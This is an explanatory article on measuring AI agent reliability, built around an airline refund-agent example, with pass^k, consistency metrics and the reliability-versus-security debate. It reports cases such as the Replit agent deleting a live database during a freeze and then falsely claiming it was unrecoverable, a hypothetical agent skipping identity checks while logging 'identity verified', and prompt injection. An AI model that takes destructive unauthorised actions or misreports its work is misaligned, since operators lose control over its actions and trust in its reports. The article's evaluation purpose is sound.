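# Testing the reliability of AI agents in simulation before they are put to use

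## What it means for an AI agent to be reliable

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can search a database, edit a file or issue a payment. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and analyse data. An agent's mistakes can do far more harm than a badly worded answer, so developers first test agents in simulation, where they handle invented requests and work on a copy of the database instead of the real one.

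Most tests of AI agents produce a single number, the share of tasks the agent gets right. That number doesn't measure reliability, which is how dependably an agent behaves under ordinary variation and accidental faults, with no attacker present. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

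### An airline agent that handles refunds

Suppose an airline has an agent handle refund requests. A written policy requires it to verify the caller's identity before opening an account, send any refund above $500 to a supervisor, and get the customer's explicit consent before changing a booking. It has tools for looking up an order, checking a caller's identity, paying a refund, and passing the case to a human.

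The model in an AI agent can only write text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives the model the policy and the conversation so far, finds and runs any tool call in its output, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) define an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, so the same model in a new scaffold counts as a different agent.

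A run is one attempt at one request, from start to finish. Its trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes, such as looking up the order, verifying the caller, checking the ticket against the policy and paying. The outcome is what happened, which may differ from what the agent tells the customer. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

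Now a customer asks, "Can I get a refund for order 12345?" The airline runs this request five times, with the same order and the same policy. The agent approves the refund three times and denies it twice. Rabanser and colleagues use this case to illustrate a lack of consistency, which is how alike an agent's results, actions and costs are when the same task is repeated. If the policy settles the matter, some of those five decisions are wrong, and two customers in identical positions may get opposite treatment. Varying actions matter too, even where the result is right, because an auditor cannot check a procedure that changes from run to run. As for costs, Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request. (Consistency is no virtue everywhere. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas each time is a poor one.)

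Suppose next that the agent approves that request on all five runs but denies "I'd like my money back for 12345" on all five runs. The agent is consistent, but it lacks robustness, which is how well performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools change. A format change can also cause the agent to make mistakes. For example, it could misread the refund deadline if a software update makes the order database return "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".

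Predictability is how well a user can tell in advance whether the agent will succeed. Testers usually measure it through the agent's stated confidence. Suppose an airline has staff review every decision in which the agent reports less than 85% confidence. If the agent denies a valid claim and reports 95% confidence, nobody catches the mistake. Stated confidence can be too high, as with a code-reviewing agent in Rabanser and colleagues' examples that is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. It can also be correct on average but useless for choosing which decisions to check, as when an agent reports 70% confidence in every decision and gets 70% of them right.

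In the last case, a caller offers a booking reference unprompted, and the agent skips the identity check and makes the change the caller wanted. The caller was the account holder and no harm followed, so a test that checks only the final state of the database would pass the run. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a failure because the next person with that reference may not be the account holder. They class it under safety, which they define only as keeping failures rare and their damage limited.

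Two variations on this case illustrate two more properties, coherence and graceful handling. Coherence is how well an agent's statements and actions fit together, both within an interaction and from one to the next. If the agent skips the check and then writes "identity verified" in the case notes, it fails on coherence because its statement contradicts its actions. Graceful handling means recovering, asking, escalating or stopping harmlessly when a task cannot go as planned. The agent fails on this if the identity tool times out and it goes ahead anyway, instead of trying the tool again, asking for other proof or calling in a human.

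### What an average success rate hides

Two agents are tested on a hundred kinds of refund request, and each gets 60% of requests right. Agent A handles the same sixty kinds correctly every time and the other forty wrongly every time. Agent B has a 60% chance of handling each request correctly, whatever its kind. A benchmark that reports average success gives both agents the same score.

The airline could tell the two agents apart. Staff can find the forty kinds of request that agent A gets wrong, such as those involving partly used tickets, and route them to a human. They can't do this with agent B, because it can fail on any kind of request. If every request is run five times, agent A gets 60% of them right all five times, while agent B does so for about 8% (0.6⁵). Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k separate runs.

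Real agents fall between the two. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. One agent, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 15.5% on all five attempts, and 52.9% on at least one. If it had failed on the same problems every time, like agent A, all three figures would be 34.4%. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 0.5% of the problems every time and 88% at least once. So this agent solved some problems reliably, never solved 47.1%, and solved the other 37.4% on some attempts but not others.

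An agent that succeeds only some of the time can still be useful if a program can check its results. For example, a developer can let a coding agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests. But an agent that handles airline refunds has to be right the first time, because the airline can't try several decisions on the same request and keep the correct one.

An average also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that are both right 80% of the time. When they fail, one misnames folders and the other permanently deletes shared documents. *New Paper*, a plain-language companion piece by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of its failures.

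### Why the same request can end differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the top scorer. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

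p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate this in *The Token Not Taken* with a refund-support agent choosing its next action from four options. For simplicity, they treat each action as one token, and they give the actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
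| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, then, about one run in five escalates the case at a point where most runs look up the order. A different token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call. That call returns different information, which is added to the text the model uses to compute its next step, so the two runs may continue to differ until they end.

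Setting the temperature to zero does not always produce identical answers to identical requests. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token each time, which should make the answers repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

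The cause starts with floating-point arithmetic, in which computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Given exactly the same work, the machine adds numbers in the same order, so rounding gives the same result each time. But a shared server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, which can change the order of addition. The airline's request therefore gets very slightly different scores depending on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. This usually doesn't affect which token ranks first, but it can when two tokens are almost tied.

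Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. A test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the new routines. The operator of a server can therefore remove this source of variation, but only by accepting slower processing.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces the effect of numerical noise on token probabilities across several kinds of chip, and finds the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds for agents, noise should rarely change decisions on clear-cut refund requests but could change decisions on borderline ones, where customers are most likely to complain of unequal treatment.

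Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect on whole agents. They took three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings per model, and ran each combination ten times over the 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass to another. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread, and one agent at that setting scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Pairs of runs typically diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. Lowering the temperature can even reduce scores. With one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, though another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant change.

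A good deal of the variation between runs comes from outside the model. A row in the order database changes, a tool times out, the clock passes a refund deadline, or the provider installs a new version of the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed, the number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable, prevents none of these. To repeat a run exactly, a tester must also freeze the text the model receives and the answers the tools give. One attraction of simulation is that the tester can reset the airline's database before every run, so any remaining variation comes from the agent and the servers it runs on.

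### Three failures on record

Two of the best-documented cases concern chatbots that gave information and could not act on it. They still show the properties failing in public.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused him the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

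Rabanser and colleagues treat the case as a failure of predictability, since nothing in the chatbot's reply signalled doubt. It was at least as clearly a failure of coherence, since the reply contradicted the page it linked to. The case is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was.

The second case involved a real agent. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's output afterwards included the claim that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it. The agent failed at graceful handling because it ran a destructive command when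 it could have stopped without harm, and it failed at predictability because it made a confident and false statement about recovery.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" at empty query results deserves little weight because it is generated text, not a record of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that development and live databases would be separated automatically from then on. This fix changes what the agent can access but does not change the model.

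New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It said that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, though the voucher rule has rare exceptions. When Quartz asked about vouchers, it got the correct answer. A tenant lawyer asked the bot whether tenants may withhold rent when a landlord neglects repairs, and it answered with a flat "no". THE CITY (2024) then asked the same question twice more in exactly the same words, and both replies differed drastically from the one the lawyer got. The bot was inconsistent, but the reporters suspected that the city was altering it at the time, so an update may explain part of the difference.

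The lapse in coherence is easier to establish. The bot's page warned users not to treat its replies as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the bot whether users could treat its replies that way, it answered yes. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), after the new mayor called it "functionally unusable".

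### Reliability in aviation, nuclear power and cars

Engineers have a long-standing definition of reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues survey the additional requirements in industries where failures can kill people. Flight-critical software must behave deterministically, and aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators set mandatory response times for reactor computers, and analysts model thousands of ways a plant could fail, with a probability for each. Car makers test how a vehicle copes with failed sensors and bad weather, and one of their standards covers accidents that happen while every component works as designed. These approaches assume an agreed notion of failure, a known mix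 of demands on the system and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents so far have none of these. The refund agent can reach the right decision by taking forbidden steps, its customers can write anything, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore offer their measures as a working substitute while the field develops a formal definition.

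## Whether reliability and security are separate problems

None of the failures described so far needed an attacker. But an airline's agent will also meet people who want it to fail, such as a fraudster seeking a refund on somebody else's ticket. Security is how well a system withstands such people. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, while others, including several governments' cyber agencies, treat even an agent's unprovoked mistakes as a security matter. A company that tests agents has to take a position on this, because a good result on reliability tests is evidence that an agent is secure if reliability and security are one problem, but very weak evidence if they are separate.

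### The case for keeping them apart

Ordinary customers aren't trying to make an agent fail, so a tester can estimate the failure rate by sampling requests in the proportions customers usually make them, with so many about cancelled flights and so many about misspelt names. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes this as operational testing, where a major concern is whether the sample represents real use. It lists penetration testing elsewhere, among the checks that a system cannot do more than its specification allows. An attacker picks whichever request is most likely to work, so a tester worried about attackers has to search for the worst request, however rare it is.

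Suppose a flaw makes the agent pay an invalid refund on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. An airline with 1,000 requests a day would make about one such payment a day, and might accept that. If an attacker makes 1,000 tries, each with the same independent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. In general, an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − pass^k.

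That calculation understates the airline's risk because it assumes that failures occur at random. If a particular wording triggers the flaw, an attacker who finds that wording succeeds on every later try. The failure rate among ordinary customers stays at 1 in 1,000 because few of them use those words.

Testing an agent on a larger sample of requests doesn't show how often it will fail when attacked. If 3,000 sampled requests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced at least one failure in 95% of such samples. But this limit applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the sample, and an attacker's requests are not drawn from that mix.

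Consistency is usually good in an agent, but it can even help an attacker. In the earlier example, agent A always fails on the same forty kinds of refund request, while agent B fails at random. An attacker who finds one of the forty before the staff do can exploit it every time, whereas agent B would still block six tries in ten.

### Malicious and accidental faults

Avižienis and his co-authors wanted to bring together two research communities. Dependability researchers had studied breakdowns and honest mistakes, which they came to see were only part of the problem. Security researchers had concentrated on keeping information secret, then realized that they also had to keep it unaltered and keep systems running. Avižienis and his co-authors define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable. They break dependability and security down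 into six attributes, two of which belong to both.

| Attribute | Belongs to | A failure of it in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Both | The agent is down and nobody can claim |
| Integrity | Both | The agent changes the wrong booking |
| Reliability | Dependability | The agent works all morning, then starts to deny valid claims |
| Safety | Dependability | The agent cancels every ticket on a full flight |
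| Maintainability | Dependability | Staff cannot correct the refund policy without breaking something else |
| Confidentiality | Security | The agent reads one customer's itinerary to another |

Reliability in this table means only that correct service continues without a break. AI agent researchers use the word more broadly, to mean something closer to dependability as a whole.

The causes of failure can be separated more clearly than the attributes can. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to do harm, while building the system or while using it. All other human-made faults are nonmalicious. They include slips as well as bad decisions, such as an operator's choice to break a procedure without realising the damage this will cause.

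So far this favours treating reliability and security as separate problems. But Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. This vulnerability is usually a programmer's honest mistake. They compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets into a machine because someone left out the shielding. An attack therefore often combines a malicious act with the sort of accidental flaw that reliability tests look for.

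Their view of probability creates difficulties for both sides. They thought nobody could yet give a meaningful probability that a system would withstand deliberate attack, because there was no accepted theory. That supports measuring security differently from reliability. But they said the same of safety against accidental design faults, and an agent's mistakes look more like design faults than failures from worn-out parts. An agent's failure rate is usable only as long as its customers resemble those in the test.

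### Errors and attacks in European law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, treats reliability and security separately. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which either serve listed purposes such as hiring or form part of regulated products such as machinery. An airline's refund agent is probably not one. Paragraph 4, as given in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article covers attacks separately, under cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead a model and breaches of confidentiality.

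The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under the amendment, regulators will treat such a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of that act. The maker must still demonstrate the system's resilience to errors and faults, which the provision does not cover.

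### The case for joining them

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to make AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set out three categories of risk that come from having a machine learning model inside the system:

1. Attacks by outsiders, through the data that a model learns from or the data it reads while in use.
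2. Models with backdoors that somebody placed there on purpose.
3. Models that nobody has compromised, but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity.

The examples for the third category were models that pursue the wrong objectives or that meet the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

Five researchers at Princeton, four of whom had worked on the reliability measurements of Rabanser and colleagues, replied that plain unreliability also belongs in the third category. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (9 March 2026), they argue that an agent without bad objectives can still be a threat if it behaves differently each time. Their example is the refund agent that approves three of five identical claims.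 They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policies and access controls inconsistently.

The Princeton researchers also argue that an agent that can't tell when it is likely to fail will not call in a human, so nobody is watching when it does fail. If other agents use its output, they may accept one wrong result as a premise and build on it. Some mistakes do the same damage an intruder might, such as deleting a live database. The researchers support their argument with tests of 14 models on a dozen measures, and ask for stricter thresholds where an agent acts without human review. They say existing security frameworks deal with adversaries and do not fully cover these risks, whereas aviation and nuclear engineers treat internal failures as a central concern.

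Only some bugs would count as security flaws under the 2004 definition from Avižienis and colleagues, under which security is the absence of unauthorised access to a system's state or unauthorised handling of it. If the agent misreads a date and wrongly pays a $200 refund, the payment is improper, but the airline did authorise the agent to make payments of that size. If it pays $900 without sending the case to a supervisor, it has exceeded its authority, and that is a security failure even if the customer is honest. The argument from Princeton is strong for failures like the second but rather weak for failures like the first. Its refund example is ambiguous, since it could be an error of judgement within the agent's authority, and the skipped identity check would have been a better example.

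Security agencies have moved some way towards the Princeton position. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, covers risks from agents' own behaviour as well as threats and vulnerabilities. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The agency treated this unauthorised change to a record as part of its work, although the behaviour was unintended.

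The companies that build the models took a position in between. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, named agents' reliability and their resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that an agent will read, as two things to improve. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asked for repeatable methods to measure both, which amounts to measuring two quantities in one testing programme.

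### What the US government has published since

In May 2026 the agency published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a reading of the same replies by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one.

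Two later documents classify accidents and attacks separately. By then the center had a new name, and the documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If text planted by an attacker led to the action, the action counts as instructed, so the document does not treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident.

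The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity, as when an agent makes unauthorised financial transactions.

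Then on 9 November the agency released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. According to the accompanying bulletin (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents, and comments are open until 18 December. So the government agrees with the Princeton researchers that an agent can do serious harm with no adversary involved, but it has given that harm its own name and kept a separate vocabulary for attacks.

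### One wrong refund with two possible causes

Suppose the agent pays out $300 for a ticket that the airline already refunded yesterday. The cause could be that the agent read a day-old copy of the database, or that somebody planted an instruction to pay in text the agent read while handling the claim. The airline loses $300 either way, and an end-state check, which grades a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, fails both runs. Both runs also lack the same safeguard, a requirement that the agent check the ticket's payment history against the live record.

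The two causes differ in how often the airline should expect them. If the database copy is out of date for 1 request in 500, and 1 in 100 of those requests concerns a ticket already refunded, the agent will meet this problem about once in 50,000 requests until somebody changes the system. A planted instruction has no such predictable rate, because it may never appear, or an attacker may use it a thousand times next week after it works once. The airline should also respond differently. Engineers can repair the database copy, but after an attack someone has to find out where the text came from and which other cases it affected.

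Sorting events by cause, as the October document does, also leaves a gap. The planted instruction is not a control incident, because an adversary directed the action. The stale record probably isn't one either, because the agent followed its policy on the information it had. The agent was still wrong, and people would look for that kind of error only in ordinary reliability testing.

The skipped identity check gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent skips the check on 1 call in 200, and 1 caller in 1,000 is an impostor. If the two are unrelated, an impostor gets through on 1 call in 200,000, and an airline that ranked flaws by the harm they do would put this one near the bottom. But if impostors learn what makes the agent skip the check, they all get through, which is 1 call in 1,000. The harm is then 200 times greater, even before more impostors hear about the flaw. In the 2004 terminology,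 the reliability test has found a vulnerability before any attacker did, but its result badly understates the harm the vulnerability could do.

### Tests and remedies that carry over

Reliability tests are better at revealing insecurity than at ruling it out. An attacker can always send ordinary requests, so if the agent wrongly pays out on 1% of those, an attacker can succeed at least that often. But a low failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't limit how often a determined attacker can succeed. The same is true of tests that reword a request at random. If some rewordings change the agent's decision, an attacker can easily find one, but if twenty rewordings make no difference, another still might.

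Of the reliability tests in the Princeton University proposals, the one that carries over best to security is to write down the agent's operational constraints and record how often and how badly it breaks them. Testers can use the same list of rules whether the test customer is honest or not. Fault injection, in which testers make tools fail on purpose, carries over partly. An agent that stops when a tool returns garbled data will also stop if an attacker garbled it, but an attacker would prefer false data that looks normal. Tests of the agent's stated confidence probably carry over worst, because testers check it on ordinary requests and there is no reason to expect it to stay accurate on requests chosen because they mislead the model.

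Security testing can also inform reliability testing. When security testers find a request that makes the agent skip the identity check, developers can add it to the reliability tests and run it again after every update. But the testers' success rate is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail ordinary customers, because the testers were deliberately trying to make it fail.

Remedies carry over best between reliability and security when they don't depend on why the agent went wrong. The airline could build its booking tool to refuse any change until the identity tool has confirmed the caller. This would stop an agent that forgets the check as well as one that has been deceived. Limiting an agent's access and providing a way to reverse its actions work in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require, and the Princeton researchers think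 a way to reverse actions is especially important where no human reviews the agent's work.

Other remedies for unreliability do little against an attacker. Suppose the airline runs three copies of the agent on each claim and takes the majority decision. If each copy wrongly approves 10% of invalid claims, and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly approves only 2.8%. But all three copies read the same planted instruction, and an instruction that deceives one will probably deceive the others. Avižienis and colleagues made the same point about computers in general. Identical copies protect against random hardware failures, but a design flaw that recurs every time calls for separately designed versions.

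Some changes that make an agent more reliable also make it less secure. Letting a customer try again after an error is good service, but it also gives an attacker another try. When the identity tool times out, a well-behaved agent asks for another proof of identity so that it can still help the customer. If that proof is easier to fake, impostors will succeed more often when the tool is down, so the fallback has to be as strict as the check it replaces, or the agent has to pass the call to a human.

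## The case for measuring reliability as several separate properties

An airline that leaves attacks to its security team still has to decide what to measure in ordinary use. An average success rate is not enough, because it doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread. One alternative is pass^k, a stricter single number. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide reliability into twelve measures, because they think an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Pass^k is the simpler place to start, and its gaps are the reason to want the other measures.

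### Success on every run

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. An agent passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the facts the customer needed. An agent's pass^k, its chance of passing on all of k independent runs, is an average over the tasks. To estimate it for one task, the tester runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. Then

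pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the chance that k runs drawn at random from the record are all successes. With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) has a simpler formula, (c/n)^k, which gives 42% for the same record. Its estimates are too high on average, sometimes by a lot. If an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass^5 is about 3%, but the simpler formula gives about 11% on average when there are only five runs.

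Code-generation researchers already had an opposite measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must succeed every time.

The choice matters a great deal for some agents. Suppose two agents each face ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight and never the other two, while the variable agent has an 80% chance of solving each task.

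| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |

The variable agent is therefore better for a developer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while the steady agent is better for the airline.

No agent with an average of 80% can have a lower pass^5 than the variable agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. The gap between pass^k and that minimum indicates how much success depends on something that repeated runs share, such as the difficulty of the task. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on an average run and passed about 25% of them on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 2% on all eight.

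Pass^k measures the chance that an agent gets one request right all k times it is repeated, not the chance that it serves k customers in a row without a mistake. If five customers bring requests drawn at random from the ten kinds, each agent has a 33% chance of getting all five right. The steady agent is better only because staff can take over the two kinds of request it gets wrong.

Pass^k also combines how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary, and an airline may want to know these separately. An agent with a 95% chance of solving each task has a pass^5 of 77%, slightly below the steady agent's 80%, though it makes only a quarter as many mistakes. Pass^k also depends only on how each run ended. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass their check after issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. An agent with a high pass^k could also cost ten times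 more on some runs than on others, or report full confidence in the few answers it gets wrong.

### Agreement between runs

Rabanser and colleagues score each of their twelve measures from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Four of the twelve concern consistency. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. This equals the chance that two runs of the task agree minus the chance that they disagree. The steady agent scores 1.00, because it either always solves a task or never does. The variable agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1.00. That is deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from capability.

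The consistency score still depends partly on accuracy. An agent with average success rate a can't score below (2a − 1)². At an average of 50% the score can be anything from 0 to 1, but at 95% it must be at least 0.81. An agent that becomes accurate enough will therefore score as consistent even if no one worked on its consistency.

Faulty tasks can also raise the consistency score. If the answer key is wrong, an agent may fail the task on every run, which counts as perfect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the fault is more likely to be in the task than in the model.

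Five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues use, is also rather few. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04, four to one scores 0.36, and five to nothing scores 1, so the agent's score averages 0.2. The variable agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. On average, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the agent's chance of success and K is the number of runs, so a tester shouldn't compare one agent's score from five runs with another's from twenty. An easy correction is to compare every pair of runs on the same task and subtract the share that disagree from the share that agree. On average this gives 0 for the agent that succeeds half the time and 0.36 for the variable agent.

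The preprint of February 2026 used a cruder formula, which divided the measured variance in a task's results by p(1 − p). With five runs, this gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with those from the revised formula.

Two more measures compare trajectories. Suppose that on one run the refund agent verifies the caller, looks up the order, checks the policy and pays, and on another it checks the policy before looking up the order. Distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. Both runs contain the same four actions, so the score is 1. Sequence consistency compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions,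 deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Turning one of these four-step runs into the other takes two replacements, so the score is 0.5.

Suppose the agent skips the identity check on a third run but otherwise follows the usual order. This deletes one of four steps, so the run scores 0.75 against the usual one. Skipping the check lowers the score less than the swap did, even though the swap was harmless and the omission is dangerous. Trajectory consistency can show an auditor that the procedure varies, but someone still has to look at which steps changed.

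Small decisions about the formula also have large effects on the score. For the run without the identity check, distributional consistency is 0.86 if the tester uses the divergence itself and 0.63 if the tester uses its square root, as Princeton University's *Methodology* page does. That page also compares only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

The order of an agent's steps can matter even when every run ends well. Rabanser and colleagues describe an order-handling agent that sometimes charges the card before it checks the stock and sometimes after. If something interrupts the agent between those steps, only charging first can leave a customer paying for an item that is out of stock.

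The last of the four, resource consistency, is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a resource's use divided by its mean, averaged over several resources such as money, time and number of actions. The score is 0.90 if use typically varies by 10% of its mean, and 0.37 if it varies by as much as the mean. Time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are, so some of this score may have little to do with the agent.

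Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for models that allow it. They concede that this may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

### Performance under altered conditions

Three measures of robustness use one formula. The tester measures accuracy under normal conditions, changes something that shouldn't matter, measures accuracy again and calculates

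min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

In the test of prompt robustness, a language model rewrites each request five times, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the test of environment robustness, the tools return the same data in another format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". In the test of fault robustness, some tool calls time out or return errors.

Rabanser and colleagues chose a ratio so that the score would not penalize an agent for low accuracy. But the ratio can favor an agent that started with low accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18% scores 0.90, while one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, even though it still solves four times as many tasks. Anyone who publishes the ratio should also publish both accuracies.

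A ratio of averages can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and solves tasks 1 to 8 as originally worded, then tasks 3 to 10 after rewording. Its accuracy is 80% both times and its robustness score is a perfect 1, yet four of its ten results have changed. Something similar happened in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on reproducing the results of published research code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs. A tester could avoid the problem by counting how many tasks change from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and comparing that with the number that change when nothing is altered.

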